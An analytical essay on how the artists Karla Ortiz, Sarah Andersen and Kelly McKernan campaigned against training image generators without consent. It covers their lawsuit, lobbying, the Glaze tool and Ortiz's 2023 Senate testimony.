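# The public advocacy of Karla Ortiz, Sarah Andersen and Kelly McKernan on AI training and artists' consent

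## How Sarah Andersen and Kelly McKernan made their cases public, 2022 to 2023

Karla Ortiz, Sarah Andersen and Kelly McKernan are visual artists working in the United States who have campaigned since 2022 against companies that train image generators on artists' work without asking. An image generator, or text-to-image model, produces a picture from a written description called a prompt. They are best known for jointly suing three companies in January 2023. They have also argued their case outside court, in essays, in interviews and before the US Senate, where they could raise grievances that copyright law does not cover.

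Andersen draws *Sarah's Scribbles*, a semi-autobiographical webcomic she started in 2011 at age 19. McKernan, who uses the pronoun "they", paints in watercolor and acrylic in Nashville and has done work for Dark Horse Comics and the band Evanescence. Ortiz, a concept artist in San Francisco, draws the first version of what a film or game will look like. She designed the costume of Marvel's Doctor Strange.

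### How a generator learns an artist's name

The image generators Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E all opened to the public in 2022. Developers train them on captioned pictures. In rough outline, Stable Diffusion's training software adds random noise to a picture, and the model predicts which part is noise, using the caption as a hint. The software then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to correct for errors. After a very large number of rounds, the model can start with pure noise and a user's prompt and remove the noise in steps until a picture matching the prompt is left.

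The model processes an artist's name like any other word. Captions on the web often include the artist's name, so the model learns to link that name with whatever the captioned pictures have in common, such as a palette or a way of drawing eyes. Byteside's *'In the style of'* (2022) tested this on Midjourney with the prompt "money tree", then added "in the style of" Monet.

Much of the training data came from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion image and text pairs gathered from the web. Volunteers assembled it for about $10,000, according to *LAION Roars*. Christoph Schuhmann, a schoolteacher in Hamburg, co-founded the nonprofit behind it, the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network. LAION publishes an index of links to the images rather than storing them, so a company that trains a model on LAION-5B has to download the images itself. Noveck and O'Brien (2023), in *'I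 had rent due yesterday, and I'm $200 short'*, credit that design with keeping LAION largely clear of copyright challenges.

On January 13, 2023, the three artists sued Stability AI, the London company behind Stable Diffusion, along with Midjourney and the online gallery DeviantArt, in federal court in Northern California. They sued on behalf of a proposed class of "at least thousands" of other creators, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) noted, and alleged copyright infringement, violation of publicity rights and unfair competition. They asked for damages and an order to stop the companies from exploiting artists' work without consent. Both sides also argued in public from the start. The artists' lawyers put up a website about the case, and AI enthusiasts answered with one called "Stable Diffusion Frivolous", where they compared objectors to "whittlers mad at power tools", as quoted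 in Center for Art Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Artists' Intellectual Property* (2024). The case was still in progress in April 2026, when the Click Here podcast episode *Rage against the machine* (2026) covered it.

### Andersen's essay

Two weeks before the filing, on December 31, 2022, the New York Times published a guest essay by Andersen (2022), *The Alt-Right Manipulated My Comic. Then A.I. Claimed It*. The first half is almost entirely about an earlier misuse of her work. In late 2016, Andersen wrote, users of /pol/, a political board on the anonymous forum 4chan, began editing her comics into propaganda that advocated genocide and denied the Holocaust. She thought she had been a typical target because she was a woman with a feminist-leaning strip, drawn so simply that anyone could alter it. Some readers believed the fakes. She received outraged messages, had to make her position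 clear to her publisher, and changed her phone number because of late-night calls.

Someone also appeared to have made a typeface out of her handwriting. She considered her handwriting, like her name and the color of her eyes, something that defines her, and felt that the maker "was trying to program a piece of my soul." One of the edited comics ran alongside the essay. It keeps her drawings but replaces her words with false ones in the imitation handwriting. She thought that if the text had fitted the speech bubbles better, she could hardly have told the comic from her own work.

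Then, in October 2022, a fan sent Andersen a picture over Twitter that the fan had generated using her name as the prompt. It was imperfect, but she recognized the contours of her style. The fan presumably meant well, but Andersen was alarmed by how little labor the picture had taken. Every 4chan forgery had taken somebody time at a drawing program, which had allowed her to "outpace them and salvage my career." A generator needed only seconds, and as generators got better, she expected to lose the protection that slow forgery had given her.

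Andersen calls the false Andersen of 2016 a "shadow" version of herself, and in the rest of the essay she applies the idea to other people. She writes that Stable Diffusion prompts had used the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy illustrator, more than 100,000 times, so a client looking for his work might find imitations he had never approved. She also names the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, whom people had already put into fake pornography and who could expect more of it. Andersen argues that anyone whose face or handwriting a program can learn will eventually have a shadow self to deal with, and that members of marginalized groups will probably suffer most.

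Andersen wrote that companies had built the generators "on the backs of our copyrighted work," and that many artists had found nearly their whole portfolios in the training data. But the injuries she describes in detail are to her identity. People attached false politics to her name and copied her handwriting. US copyright law protects neither an artist's general style nor the design of a typeface. A consent rule might not have stopped the people she most feared, either. She points out that others were using LAION's open data to build generators without the usual guardrails, and a harasser willing to do that would not ask for her consent. A consent rule could still keep her name from working as a ready-made prompt in the big commercial products, which would help her because her complaint is about how easy imitation had become.

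Andersen acknowledges that she had tried several generators and found that none yet imitated her well enough to threaten her career directly, though she was almost certain this would change. She reports no case of anyone using a generator to harass her. The essay is therefore a forecast, though she had already lived through a slower version of what she was predicting. She does not mention a lawsuit.

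The companies already had a general answer to such complaints. In December 2022 David Holz, the chief executive of Midjourney, told the Associated Press that people may look at someone else's picture, learn from it and make a similar one, and likened his software to them. CBS News' *Artists sue AI company for billions, alleging "parasite" app used their work* repeated the remark after the lawsuit was filed. Andersen makes a reply of sorts in her essay, where she writes that a human copyist cannot help varying the weight of a line or adding something of their own. To show how personal such choices are, she explains that her character's striped shirt is a nod to the hero of *Calvin and Hobbes*. This example rather helps Holz, because she took the shirt, one of the features by which she recognized herself in the generated pictures, from another cartoonist. Her point about speed is stronger,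 because one admirer who borrows a shirt does not produce thousands of imitation strips that anyone can call up under the original cartoonist's name.

### Who built Stable Diffusion

Andersen's essay claimed that "most, if not all" generators had her work in their training data, which goes further than her evidence. She had looked herself up on haveibeentrained.com, a site for searching LAION's collections, and her comics filled the screen. That is good evidence about models trained on LAION data, but the site doesn't cover other training data.

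She also wrote that Stability AI had partly funded LAION, a separate entity, and had then used "its nonprofit research arm" to create Stable Diffusion before commercializing it in "a new model called DreamStudio." For this passage she linked to an essay by the technology writer Andy Baio, whose account differs slightly. *Data Laundering*, a newsletter article, quotes Baio as writing that a university and a nonprofit collected the data and trained the model. In his account, Stability AI funded both, but neither was an arm of the company, which could sell the result through its product DreamStudio.

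Critics call this arrangement data laundering. If anything, the correction strengthens their argument, because a company can disown outside researchers more easily than its own staff. In an excerpt in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2022), Baio argued that outsourcing the work to noncommercial bodies lets corporations "avoid accountability and potential legal liability." He was more tentative about the law than Andersen, who wrote of "a legal loophole" as though it existed. Baio thought it unclear whether training on copyrighted pictures infringed copyright at all, and suggested only that a court could excuse the researchers under fair use, the US doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission. The artists later sued the companies but not LAION.

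A week after the filing, Andersen appeared on *Hard Fork*, the New York Times's technology podcast. Joanna Penn, a novelist who makes pictures with Midjourney, summarized the interview on her own podcast. According to Penn, Andersen said the artists were not trying to shut the technology down. They wanted an opt-in rule, which would require companies to get the owner's permission before training on a work, instead of an opt-out rule, which leaves owners to object. They also wanted credit, compensation for past harm, and payment for future licenses. Penn's paraphrase fits the essay, where Andersen had written that many artists were "not completely against the technology."

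An opt-in rule is simple to apply to a model that hasn't been trained yet, but Stable Diffusion had already learned from an enormous number of pictures without their owners' consent. Its developers could hardly have asked every owner afterward. For a model like that, a strict consent requirement comes close to a shutdown, whatever the artists intended.

### McKernan's discovery

McKernan had been uploading paintings to DeviantArt since their teens, for the feedback and the company. They were merely curious when the generators appeared, they told Woods and Ma (2023) for the NPR report *AI-generated images breach copyright law, artists say*. Then strangers began tagging them on Twitter in pictures they had not painted. These came from users naming artists in their prompts, which Midjourney had recommended doing with artists living or dead when it launched its beta in July 2022, according to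 Creative Bloq's *Illustrator Kelly McKernan reveals the raw impact of AI on artists' lives*. More than 50 of McKernan's paintings were in the training data. McKernan told the people tagging them that they had not consented. They also wrote to some of the companies and heard "crickets, absolutely nothing," they told Noveck and O'Brien.

DeviantArt then began selling subscriptions to its own generator, which made McKernan livid. In December 2022 they posted online that they were a small artist and a single mother, and that the generators were hurting their career. The post went viral. Ortiz, who was already gathering artists for a possible class action, saw it and asked McKernan to join, as McKernan recalled in an episode of *Click Here* that MIT CSAIL Alliances rebroadcast in 2024.

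McKernan has described the pictures differently in different interviews. They told TIME that the images resembled "unfinished sketches in my head", and NPR that they could see their own hand in them. On *Click Here* they said that the first ones did not look like their work and merely carried their name. Both could be true of different pictures, since generators' results vary considerably between attempts. The difference matters for the lawsuit because a picture that only carries an artist's name is a much weaker example of copying than one that reproduces a painting.

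Two figures circulated in 2023 for how often people used AI to imitate McKernan's style. TIME, which put McKernan on its list of the hundred most influential people in AI that year, reported evidence of more than 11,000 images in their style on Midjourney's server on Discord, the chat platform where Midjourney's users typed their prompts. Woods and Ma reported that people had used "in the style of Kelly McKernan" in prompts more than 12,000 times. Emma Quinn's *Artists Against AI*, a law review post, misreported this as 12,000 images, though one prompt usually returns several. Neither figure shows how many people were involved or how many used the images commercially. Both probably miss many cases, because people who run Stable Diffusion on their own computers leave no public record.

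### Lost work

McKernan's commissions were mostly book covers for self-publishing authors and album art for Nashville musicians. They said on *Click Here* that they used to get three or four small projects a month, perhaps enough to pay the rent, but that this fell to "one to zero" after the generators arrived. Their income dropped from about $32,000 a year to about $22,000, and they went back to teaching illustration to make up the difference. In August 2023 they told the Associated Press: "I had rent due yesterday, and I'm $200 short." *Fortune* ran that story under a headline saying McKernan was suing OpenAI, which was not a defendant.

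This is decent evidence that McKernan was in trouble, but much weaker evidence about why. The timing fits AI as a cause, and an author with a small budget could now type McKernan's name into a generator and get something "good enough, at a fraction of the price," as McKernan told TIME. But McKernan doesn't identify a client who did so in any of these interviews. Noveck and O'Brien mention that the pandemic had already made a precarious living harder. McKernan also told Creative Bloq that before joining the lawsuit they had felt hopeless and stopped painting, which could have reduced their income even if no client had left. (If so, the generators would still be partly to blame, though indirectly.) Asked about the fall in income, McKernan said, "I can't say for certain how much of that is due to AI," but thought that at least some of it was.

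That seems about right, and it is more careful than some of what others said on McKernan's behalf. The host of *Click Here* told listeners that each picture a stranger made with McKernan's name meant one less illustration needed from McKernan. At four commissions a month, 12,000 commissions would have taken 250 years. Most of those prompts must have come from people who were never going to hire anyone. One person's accounts cannot show how many commissions disappeared. That would require clients willing to say what they had bought instead, or a comparison between artists whose names were popular as prompts and similar artists whose names were not.

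McKernan also complained that, for a time, a Google search for "Kelly McKernan artwork" returned a Midjourney picture as its top result. Anyone who ran the search could have seen this damage to the artist's name, which is very close to what Andersen had feared for Rutkowski.

McKernan told Creative Bloq that they had no issue with AI itself but objected to how companies had built it. They argued that an opt-out rule puts the burden on people who mostly have no idea that they are affected: "How can they opt out when they don't even know they're in?" This argument for opt-in does not depend on lost income. It is a strong point against opt-out as it stood in 2023, but it concerns notice as much as permission, and a company could partly answer it by telling every artist what it had collected.

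Opponents denied that the companies needed permission. Stability AI told NPR that anyone who doubted this was fair use "does not understand the technology and misunderstands the law." Andres Guadamuz, a legal scholar at the University of Sussex, disputed the artists' lawsuit's description of a generator as a 21st-century collage tool. He told Woods and Ma that a model learns patterns and styles, which copyright does not cover, and that collage is an accepted art form anyway. By that summer the judge had also expressed some doubt about the infringement claims. McKernan guessed that proper regulation could take five to ten years, and did not think they could wait that long.

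## Organizing artists and hiring a lobbyist, April 2022 to June 2023

Ortiz had come across the problem months before Andersen or McKernan. In April 2022, she recalled in her *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz* (2023) to the US Senate, she found a website called Weird and Wonderful AI Art. It showed pictures it called "studies" beside the names of artists, some of them close friends of hers. She thought at first that it might be a university project, she told the technology site Disconnect, but the friends she contacted had never heard of it. The site was also selling mugs and digital collectibles that looked like the studies. When the artists asked its operators to take their names down, nobody answered. (The published interview dates all this to April 2020, which looks like a slip. AFP's *Artist Karla Ortiz sees AI 'identity theft', not promise* (2023) also points to 2022.)

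The artists let it go, since art theft was nothing new in their trade. Ortiz changed her mind in August and September 2022, when Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E were becoming popular. She spent several afternoons searching the training data for artists she knew and kept finding them, along with nearly all of her own work. She took this to the Concept Art Association, an advocacy organization for artists in entertainment, where she was a board member. The association held an online town hall in early September. Ortiz brought in Abhishek Gupta of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and asked him whether what she had found was bad. She said he was horrified, as was every other expert she consulted, including professors at the University of Chicago and researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute.

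That reassured her that she had understood the technology, but the people she names do not represent the whole field. They are ethics researchers and academics, and none had built a commercial image generator. Machine-learning experts also could not tell her whether the training was legal.

### The fundraiser and its rules

In December 2022, the Concept Art Association launched *Protecting Artists from AI Technologies*, a GoFundMe appeal for $270,000. Ortiz reasoned that artists should hire a lobbyist because companies had them. The budget included $187,500, nearly 70% of the total, for a full-time lobbyist in Washington for one year, and $40,000 for an employee to coordinate policy and publicity. The smallest item was $100 for fliers at an event for legislators, and there was no money set aside for litigation.

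The campaign reached its target within months, according to *Progress in the fight against unethical AI* (Combrinck, 2025). The page now shows $285,560 from about 5,100 donations, an average of roughly $56. Some of that money may have come in after the association reused the page for a second year's appeal.

The association said it was "not anti-tech" and set out how it wanted future generators to work. It said companies should train only on public-domain material or stock photo sets they had bought, and should urgently remove artists' work from existing datasets and models. Artists who opted in would get an upfront sum, plus royalties each time a generation used their work. Companies would also owe every affected artist back pay, per generation, for the time the companies had been operating for profit.

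Removal was the most drastic of these demands. The association wanted this done through algorithmic disgorgement, in which a regulator makes a company delete models built on improperly obtained data. Ortiz told the Senate that it was nearly impossible to remove what a large model had learned from particular pictures without destroying the model and starting again. The appeal acknowledged that companies might have to destroy their models. Doing so would still have left the copies of Stable Diffusion already on people's computers.

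The association's rule on stock photos was oddly lenient by comparison. As written, it seems to allow companies to train on their stock libraries without asking contributors to opt in. Adobe said it had trained its Firefly generator on its own stock library, along with openly licensed and public-domain material. Ortiz later complained that the library's contributors had never had the chance to opt in.

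Whether anyone could measure payment per generation depends on what counts as using an artist's work. A company can count the prompts that contain an artist's name. That would cover much of what Ortiz and McKernan objected to, but a user who described the style without naming the artist would owe nothing. Tracing a picture back to the training images that influenced it is much harder. *How We Think About Copyright and AI Art* (Walsh 2023), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, explains part of the reason. Stable Diffusion's model is about four gigabytes and was trained on more than five billion images, which leaves less than one byte per image. The model has no separate file for each artist whose use a company could track. It also learns a style partly from other people's pictures labeled "in the style of" that artist, so some of the royalty on an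 imitation of Rutkowski's work might belong to his human imitators.

A flat fee shared among everyone in the training data would be easy to calculate but would pay very little. Midjourney reported generating 275,000 pictures a day in September 2022, according to *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on protecting artists' styles. A fee of ten cents a picture would raise about $10 million a year. Split across five billion training images, that is a fifth of a cent each, so McKernan's 50 or so paintings would earn about ten cents a year. Paying only professional artists would raise the amount, but somebody would have to decide which of the five billion images qualified.

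The association originally described a generator as "an advanced photo mixer". Like the lawsuit's description of a collage tool, this was wrong because, with rare exceptions, the model has no stored photos to mix. The association later added a longer description, which said that training extracts "an intricate statistical survey" of the dataset, and told readers that it wanted to be accurate. It left the old phrase on the page, in quotation marks, beside the new wording.

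### What the money bought

The association joined the Copyright Alliance, a Washington group that lobbies for copyright owners, and had budgeted $3,000 for the membership. It also became an early member of the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of more than 140 groups. The association's lobbyist, Cindi Merifield, began arranging meetings with congressional offices, often together with groups such as the Authors Guild.

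The US Copyright Office held four online listening sessions on AI that spring. More than 4,100 people watched them, a record for the office's events (U.S. Copyright Office, 2023). Ortiz and another member of the association, Matthew Cunningham, spoke at the session on visual art on May 2, 2023. Ortiz rejected the idea that a model learns from pictures as an artist does and called "anthropomorphizing" the tools "a fool's errand", according to *The U.S. Copyright Office Session 2*, a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. Stability AI's representative replied that training was "transformative", a term from fair use law. He added that generators' well-known trouble with hands showed that they learn from pictures rather than paste pieces of them together. He was right about the pasting, since hands copied from photographs would usually have the right number of fingers. But Ortiz's demand for consent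 doesn't depend on whether generators make collages, because Congress could require permission for learning from a picture too.

Other speakers sought something between opt-in and no rule. Adobe favored a "do not train" tag that artists could attach to their pictures. Groups representing copyright owners pointed out that companies could ignore it, as spam bots already ignore a similar tag for websites. A licensing society wanted a collective scheme to pay artists. Authors Alliance's *Copyright Office Holds Listening Session on Copyright Issues in AI-Generated Visual Works* (2023) noted that few speakers defended training as fair use, a position the Alliance itself holds, and suggested that the pending lawsuits might have made speakers cautious.

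Later in May the association took a delegation to Washington for two days. The delegation attended the first House Judiciary Committee hearing on AI and copyright and visited several legislators' offices. On the last evening the association held an event called "Artists in Action" in a House office building, where Ortiz, Cunningham and the artist Steven Zapata demonstrated their work. The association says about 80 people came, made up of members of Congress, staff and people from copyright groups, but it does not say how many were members of Congress.

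Politico covered the visit in a short item that the association reproduces. The only source for the association's influence is its own progress report to donors, whom it was about to ask for more money. The association says its lobbyist got the word "creators" into the Human Artistry Campaign's principles. It also says Representative Ted Lieu's office adopted its suggestions to limit any one industry's seats on a proposed AI commission and guarantee the creative community a place. It calls it a "huge success" that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, included a line about supporting creators in his June 2023 framework for AI policy.

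The claim about Lieu is the easiest to believe because the changes match specific requests. Schumer's staff had heard from many copyright groups, and the line the association quotes is a promise to address "copyright concerns" that doesn't mention consent. The association also credits its meetings with Senator Chris Coons for Ortiz's invitation to testify that July, a more tangible result than the others.

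### Glaze

Legislation would take years at best, and Ortiz was also helping with a defense that artists could use immediately. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*, it began when the artist Kim Van Deun emailed a University of Chicago lab, wondering whether its program Fawkes, which alters photos of faces to confuse facial recognition, could protect her art. Fawkes worked poorly for that. The researchers joined the artists' town halls and developed a new program, Glaze, which they released free in March 2023.

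Ortiz and other artists advised the researchers on how much change to a picture they would accept, and shared the team's survey with their professional networks. Ortiz was also the first person to use Glaze publicly, on her oil painting *Musa Victoriosa*, according to ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work*. In slides for a conference talk, Shan and colleagues list Andersen as a collaborator too and use McKernan's career as their case study.

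Glaze is a defense against fine-tuning, in which someone trains a finished model further on one artist's pictures. This can take as few as 20 pictures and 20 minutes on a home computer. Before the artist posts a picture, Glaze uses AI to make a copy of it in a very different style, such as a Van Gogh oil painting. It then looks for small changes to the original that will make a model register it as similar to the copy. For a picture x, Glaze searches for the change δ that minimizes the distance between Φ(x + δ) and Φ(Ω(x, T)), where Ω(x, T) is the copy in the target style T and Φ converts a picture into the list of numbers that a model works with. A cap on the size of δ keeps the change barely visible.

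The copy has the same subject as the original, so the change mostly affects style. People still see Ortiz's work, but a model fine-tuned on enough of these pictures will associate her name with a style closer to Van Gogh's.

Of the more than 1,100 artists Shan and colleagues surveyed, 97% expected AI imitation to reduce some artists' job security. Respondents heard about the survey through groups such as the Concept Art Association, so they were probably more worried than artists in general. The researchers were surprised that a major concern for most respondents was the use of their work without permission or payment, and not just the existence of AI art. One wrote that they would have "no problem" with it if companies asked and paid. These responses are good evidence that Ortiz's emphasis on consent was widely shared, at least among artists already following the issue.

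In the tests, the researchers fine-tuned models on pictures with and without Glaze and showed artists the imitations beside the real work. The artists judged the protection successful about 93% of the time when the pictures had Glaze and about 5% of the time when they didn't. When only a quarter of an artist's pictures had Glaze, the figure was still 87%. More than 92% of the artists said they would be willing to post pictures altered this much.

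These results were for the imitation methods the team tried, and Shan and colleagues warned that future methods might defeat Glaze. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that, even with existing methods, Glaze and two similar tools did not reliably stop an imitator who made a modest effort. Crowdworkers judged the imitations, partly because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study exposing the tools' limits. The Glaze team released an update in response. But Hönig and colleagues think the weakness is inherent, because an imitator who has downloaded a picture can keep trying new methods on a copy the artist can no longer change.

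In June 2025 the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025) reported significant weaknesses in Glaze and its sister tool Nightshade, which together had almost nine million downloads. Researchers have kept working on stronger versions, and the survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) covers several of them. None can protect pictures that companies have already collected, which include most of Ortiz's work. Shawn Shan, the lead student on Glaze, told ABC News that regulation and strikes would probably have a more lasting effect, and that he saw the tools more as "leverage".

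### Whose permission?

Some critics who sympathized with artists thought stronger copyright would mainly help the companies that employ them. The Copyright Alliance (2026) says it represents over two million individual creators and more than 15,000 organizations. Its board chair in June 2026, Greg Saphier, had worked for the Motion Picture Association, which lobbies for the big film studios. Studios and artists may agree that AI companies should ask permission, but studios also have an interest in paying less for art.

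EFF explained the problem in a companion to Walsh's post. A few large companies commission much of the available work and already dictate contracts. If training required permission, they could refuse to hire artists who didn't sign it away, then train their own generators and hire fewer artists. Game companies already required voice actors to record such a waiver at the start of each session. Smaller developers could not assemble a licensed dataset this way, so the largest companies would end up controlling the technology. Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025) repeats a comparison by Cory Doctorow, a writer and EFF adviser, between giving creators new copyrights and giving a bullied child extra lunch money.

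Ortiz's own career supports this objection. She told Disconnect that she had worked with Disney for about eight years, that Disney owned much of what she had made, and that nothing prevented it from training a "Karla Ortiz model" and never hiring her again. An opt-in rule gives the decision to a work's owner, which for those pictures is Disney. McKernan, however, would have a real choice under such a rule, because their clients were mostly self-publishing authors and local musicians, who have little power to demand training rights. EFF's argument is therefore strong for studio artists but fairly weak for many independent ones.

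EFF preferred the approach of the Writers Guild of America, which was negotiating a contract that would allow no credited author and no copyright for a script written by AI. A studio would have to pay a writer or give up control of the script. That fall, The Art Newspaper (2023) reported, a coalition that included the Freelancers Union called on Congress to stop corporations from registering copyright in work made largely by AI. Both proposals would make replacing artists less profitable without creating a new right that anyone could sign away.

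Ortiz agreed that artists also needed protection from their employers. She called it "gross" to make someone hand over their data to get a job. But she said concept artists could not simply copy the Writers Guild, because most are contractors and those with a union are split between two guilds, sometimes alongside the bosses who want to use AI. She has also said that joining the Copyright Alliance did not mean supporting everything it stood for, and that artists' unions belong to it too.

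This is a fair defense of the alliance, since a small association with one lobbyist needed introductions. It is a weaker defense of the opt-in rule. The 2022 appeal called for limits on how much of the creative workforce AI could replace and for AI companies to work with unions, but it did not specify who would give consent for a picture that an artist had drawn and a studio owned.

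## Karla Ortiz before the Senate, July and August 2023

On July 12, 2023, Ortiz testified about AI and copyright before the US Senate Subcommittee on Intellectual Property. Coons, whose office the Concept Art Association had lobbied, chaired the subcommittee, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina was its senior Republican. Coons opened the hearing with a song called "AI, AI". His staff had used ChatGPT to write the words and another program to imitate Frank Sinatra's voice.

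The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), lists five witnesses: Ortiz; Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI; Dana Rao, general counsel of Adobe; Matthew Sag, who taught law at Emory University; and Jeffrey Harleston, general counsel of Universal Music Group. Ortiz was the only working artist among them, and she was suing Stability AI at the time.

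### Ortiz's argument

In her five minutes, Ortiz told the senators that companies had taken almost all of her work, and the work of hundreds of thousands of other artists, to train commercial products without asking. She called this theft and said the models were "illegally trained". She was more careful in her written testimony, dated five days earlier, where she acknowledged that nobody had yet litigated the companies' claim of fair use.

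She then turned to names. The companies did not merely allow users to put artists' names in prompts, she said, but encouraged it. By her estimate, people had used Rutkowski's name about 400,000 times by December 2022. That is four times Andersen's figure, though Ortiz was also counting Midjourney and a pornography generator called Unstable Diffusion. (The transcript calls him "Frederic Koski", which is unfortunate in testimony about credit.)

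Her third complaint was that generators compete with artists in their own market. A search engine given an artist's name shows that artist's work and may bring in a client, whereas a generator returns a substitute and the company keeps the fee. Ortiz had worked on three productions that used generative AI. In *Questions from Senator Tillis for Karla Ortiz* (2023), her written answers to the subcommittee that August, she added that it had reduced her duties on them and, because she was paid by the hour, her income. She did not name the productions or say how much she lost, but her account is firsthand evidence that employers were already using generators for part of a leading concept artist's job.

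Her figures for the wider economy were much weaker. She cited an estimate by Goldman Sachs economists that generative AI could diminish or eliminate 300 million full-time jobs. In her written testimony, she compared this with the roughly 333 million full-time jobs in the US and the EU and concluded that AI threatened about 90% of them. But the 300 million jobs are worldwide, as Ortiz herself said at the hearing. The world has more than three billion workers, so the share is under a tenth. The estimate also includes both jobs that would disappear and jobs that would only shrink.

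Ortiz asked Congress for laws requiring consent, credit, compensation and transparency, "the 3Cs and a T". She wrote that she was "not fundamentally opposed" to generative AI. But when Senator Mazie Hirono asked how she would negotiate payment for her own work, Ortiz said that she loved what she did and "wouldn't outsource it to an AI". She cared most about having the choice. In August she wrote that she would prefer nobody ever trained on her work.

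These positions are consistent, but they show that consent and compensation are separate issues. A law could let companies train on everything as long as they paid every artist a fee, which would give Ortiz compensation but not the consent she put first. Harleston made the same point about musicians, some of whom refuse to license their songs to streaming services at any price. The Beatles, for example, kept their songs off these services for years.

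### Opt-in or opt-out

Coons asked Brooks whether Stability AI paid the owners of its training data. Brooks talked about the need for large and diverse datasets. When Hirono asked again, he told her that for the initial training on "those billions of images, there is no arrangement in place." The company had trained Stable Diffusion on about two billion images filtered from LAION-5B.

Brooks instead offered an opt-out, which let artists search the dataset and ask the company to leave their pictures out of future models. He said the company had received requests covering more than 160 million images and was applying those requests to upcoming training, but he did not say how many people had made them. He added that LAION had respected robots.txt, a file that website owners use to tell automated crawlers which pages to leave alone.

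PetaPixel's *Stability AI Boss Admits to Using 'Billions' of Images Without Consent* (2023) reproduced a tweet asking why Stability AI would let artists remove their work if using it was fair use. A company can offer more than the law requires, so offering removal is consistent with claiming fair use. But the company can withdraw the offer, which also doesn't bind anyone else who trains on the same images.

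Ortiz had two objections to opting out. The first, which McKernan also raised, was that people cannot object if they don't know they are included. Ortiz added that some people don't speak the language or aren't online at all, and that artists would have to check again with every new model. Strangers also repost artists' pictures without asking, so even a diligent artist could miss copies. Second, Ortiz asked what happens to someone who doesn't know how to write a robots.txt file. Artists who post on a site like DeviantArt don't control that file. The Copyright Alliance's *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Senate IP Subcommittee’s AI Hearing* adds that using it can remove an artist from search results, where clients look.

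Adobe's "do not train" tag, which Brooks also favored, would help with reposted copies if websites kept it attached. Rao thought Congress could require them to do so. The artist would still have to know about the tag and use it.

Opt-in has its own practical problem, because companies would have to find the owners of two billion images. Harleston said the music business had solved a similar problem, since streaming services licensed millions of songs. But record labels and publishers own or manage large catalogs, whereas a picture from the web may belong to anyone. His example shows that companies can license large collections, but it doesn't show that they could have licensed the images in LAION's.

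Ortiz, like the Concept Art Association, wanted companies to start again with public-domain work and add only images they had licensed. Rao provided the best evidence that this was feasible, saying Adobe had made up for the smaller dataset behind its Firefly generator with extra engineering. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked whether a company could build a sophisticated generator without using copyrighted work against its owners' wishes, he replied, "We have done it." Brooks had told the senators it was "doubtful" that such technology would be possible without fair use.

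Ortiz rejected Adobe's Firefly as a model of consent. She wrote that Adobe never asked its stock contributors to opt in, gave them no way to opt out, and gave them no chance to negotiate a price for training a competitor. She also suspected that the stock library contained AI-generated pictures, including imitations of her own work, and complained that Adobe would not publish the full training set.

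Sag disagreed with her about much else but supported part of this. In *Answers to Questions* (Sag 2023), he wrote that social media users might be surprised by how much training they had already agreed to, as might professionals who sign with stock agencies. Although Firefly is good evidence that a company can make a commercial product without scraping the web, it is therefore poor evidence that the artists whose pictures were used to train it had agreed to this use.

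Her second objection was that an opt-out comes too late for a model that already exists. Models "cannot forget", she told Tillis, and she called unlearning procedures "dead on the water", attributing this to machine-learning experts. Senator Alex Padilla asked Brooks how a system could unlearn a picture. Brooks said researchers were working on it, but for now Stability AI removed the picture from the dataset and trained a new model. He added that some releases were only adjusted versions of an older model and might retain its basic knowledge. Brooks thus conceded most of Ortiz's point, since the work of an artist who opted out would remain in every model already released, and possibly in some later ones.

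"Cannot forget" is too strong as a claim about what is technically possible. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) cites several unlearning methods, published between 2020 and 2025, that alter a finished model so it no longer reproduces particular training examples. The paper instead proposes changing how the model runs, to steer it away from a training image that a prompt would otherwise bring up.

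But neither approach gives Ortiz what she wanted. A model that can no longer reproduce one of her paintings may still have learned her palette from it, and steering the model as it runs doesn't remove what it has learned. A company would also have to do this for 160 million pictures. In October 2026, researchers were still publishing papers on how to limit copying, including *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026). Training a new model without the pictures, as Brooks described, remains the only method sure to exclude everything the old model learned from them.

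### Fair use and copying

Sag argued that training on copyrighted work is usually fair use. In his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Sag 2023), he agreed that companies copy works when they assemble training data and that they need a legal excuse for it. But courts had excused copying entire works before, when the copier did not pass the author's original expression on to a new audience. Courts let Google scan library books to make them searchable, and let a plagiarism detector store students' essays. Sag calls these uses "non-expressive", and he thought training was one too, as long as a model's output did not resemble particular works in its training data.

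Senator Marsha Blackburn asked whether it mattered that AI output competed with human work. Sag said competition was not the test. Courts had let companies copy a game console's software to learn how to make compatible games or a rival console, because the new products contained none of the original expression. On this view, copyright law does not protect artists from the competition Ortiz complained about.

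The Copyright Alliance replied that Sag had given too little weight to competition, which the Supreme Court had emphasized that May in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*. It also objected that generators are unlike anything in the earlier cases. The second objection is stronger because a generator trained on illustrations produces new works of the same kind, which a searchable index of books does not.

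Sag compared a model to a student, though he admitted in a footnote that the metaphor was imperfect. Ortiz again objected to such comparisons. She added that few people can imitate another artist convincingly, and that those who do so for profit may be committing forgery.

Sag wrote that his defense would fail if ordinary use of a generator produced infringing copies, and he saw no obvious alternative argument, except perhaps for noncommercial research. He was most worried about cartoon characters because of what he called "the Snoopy problem". A model trained on a thousand different pictures labeled "Snoopy" learns the features they all share, which are what copyright protects in a character.

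He tried it on Andersen's work by asking Midjourney for a comic in her style in which "Sarah" complains about copyright. The text in the results was gibberish, but he thought the bug-eyed heroine might be uncomfortably close to Andersen's own. This gives Andersen a better copyright argument than anything in her essay, because the law protects a distinctive character but not a style. The argument is less useful to Ortiz and McKernan, who are not known for a single recurring character.

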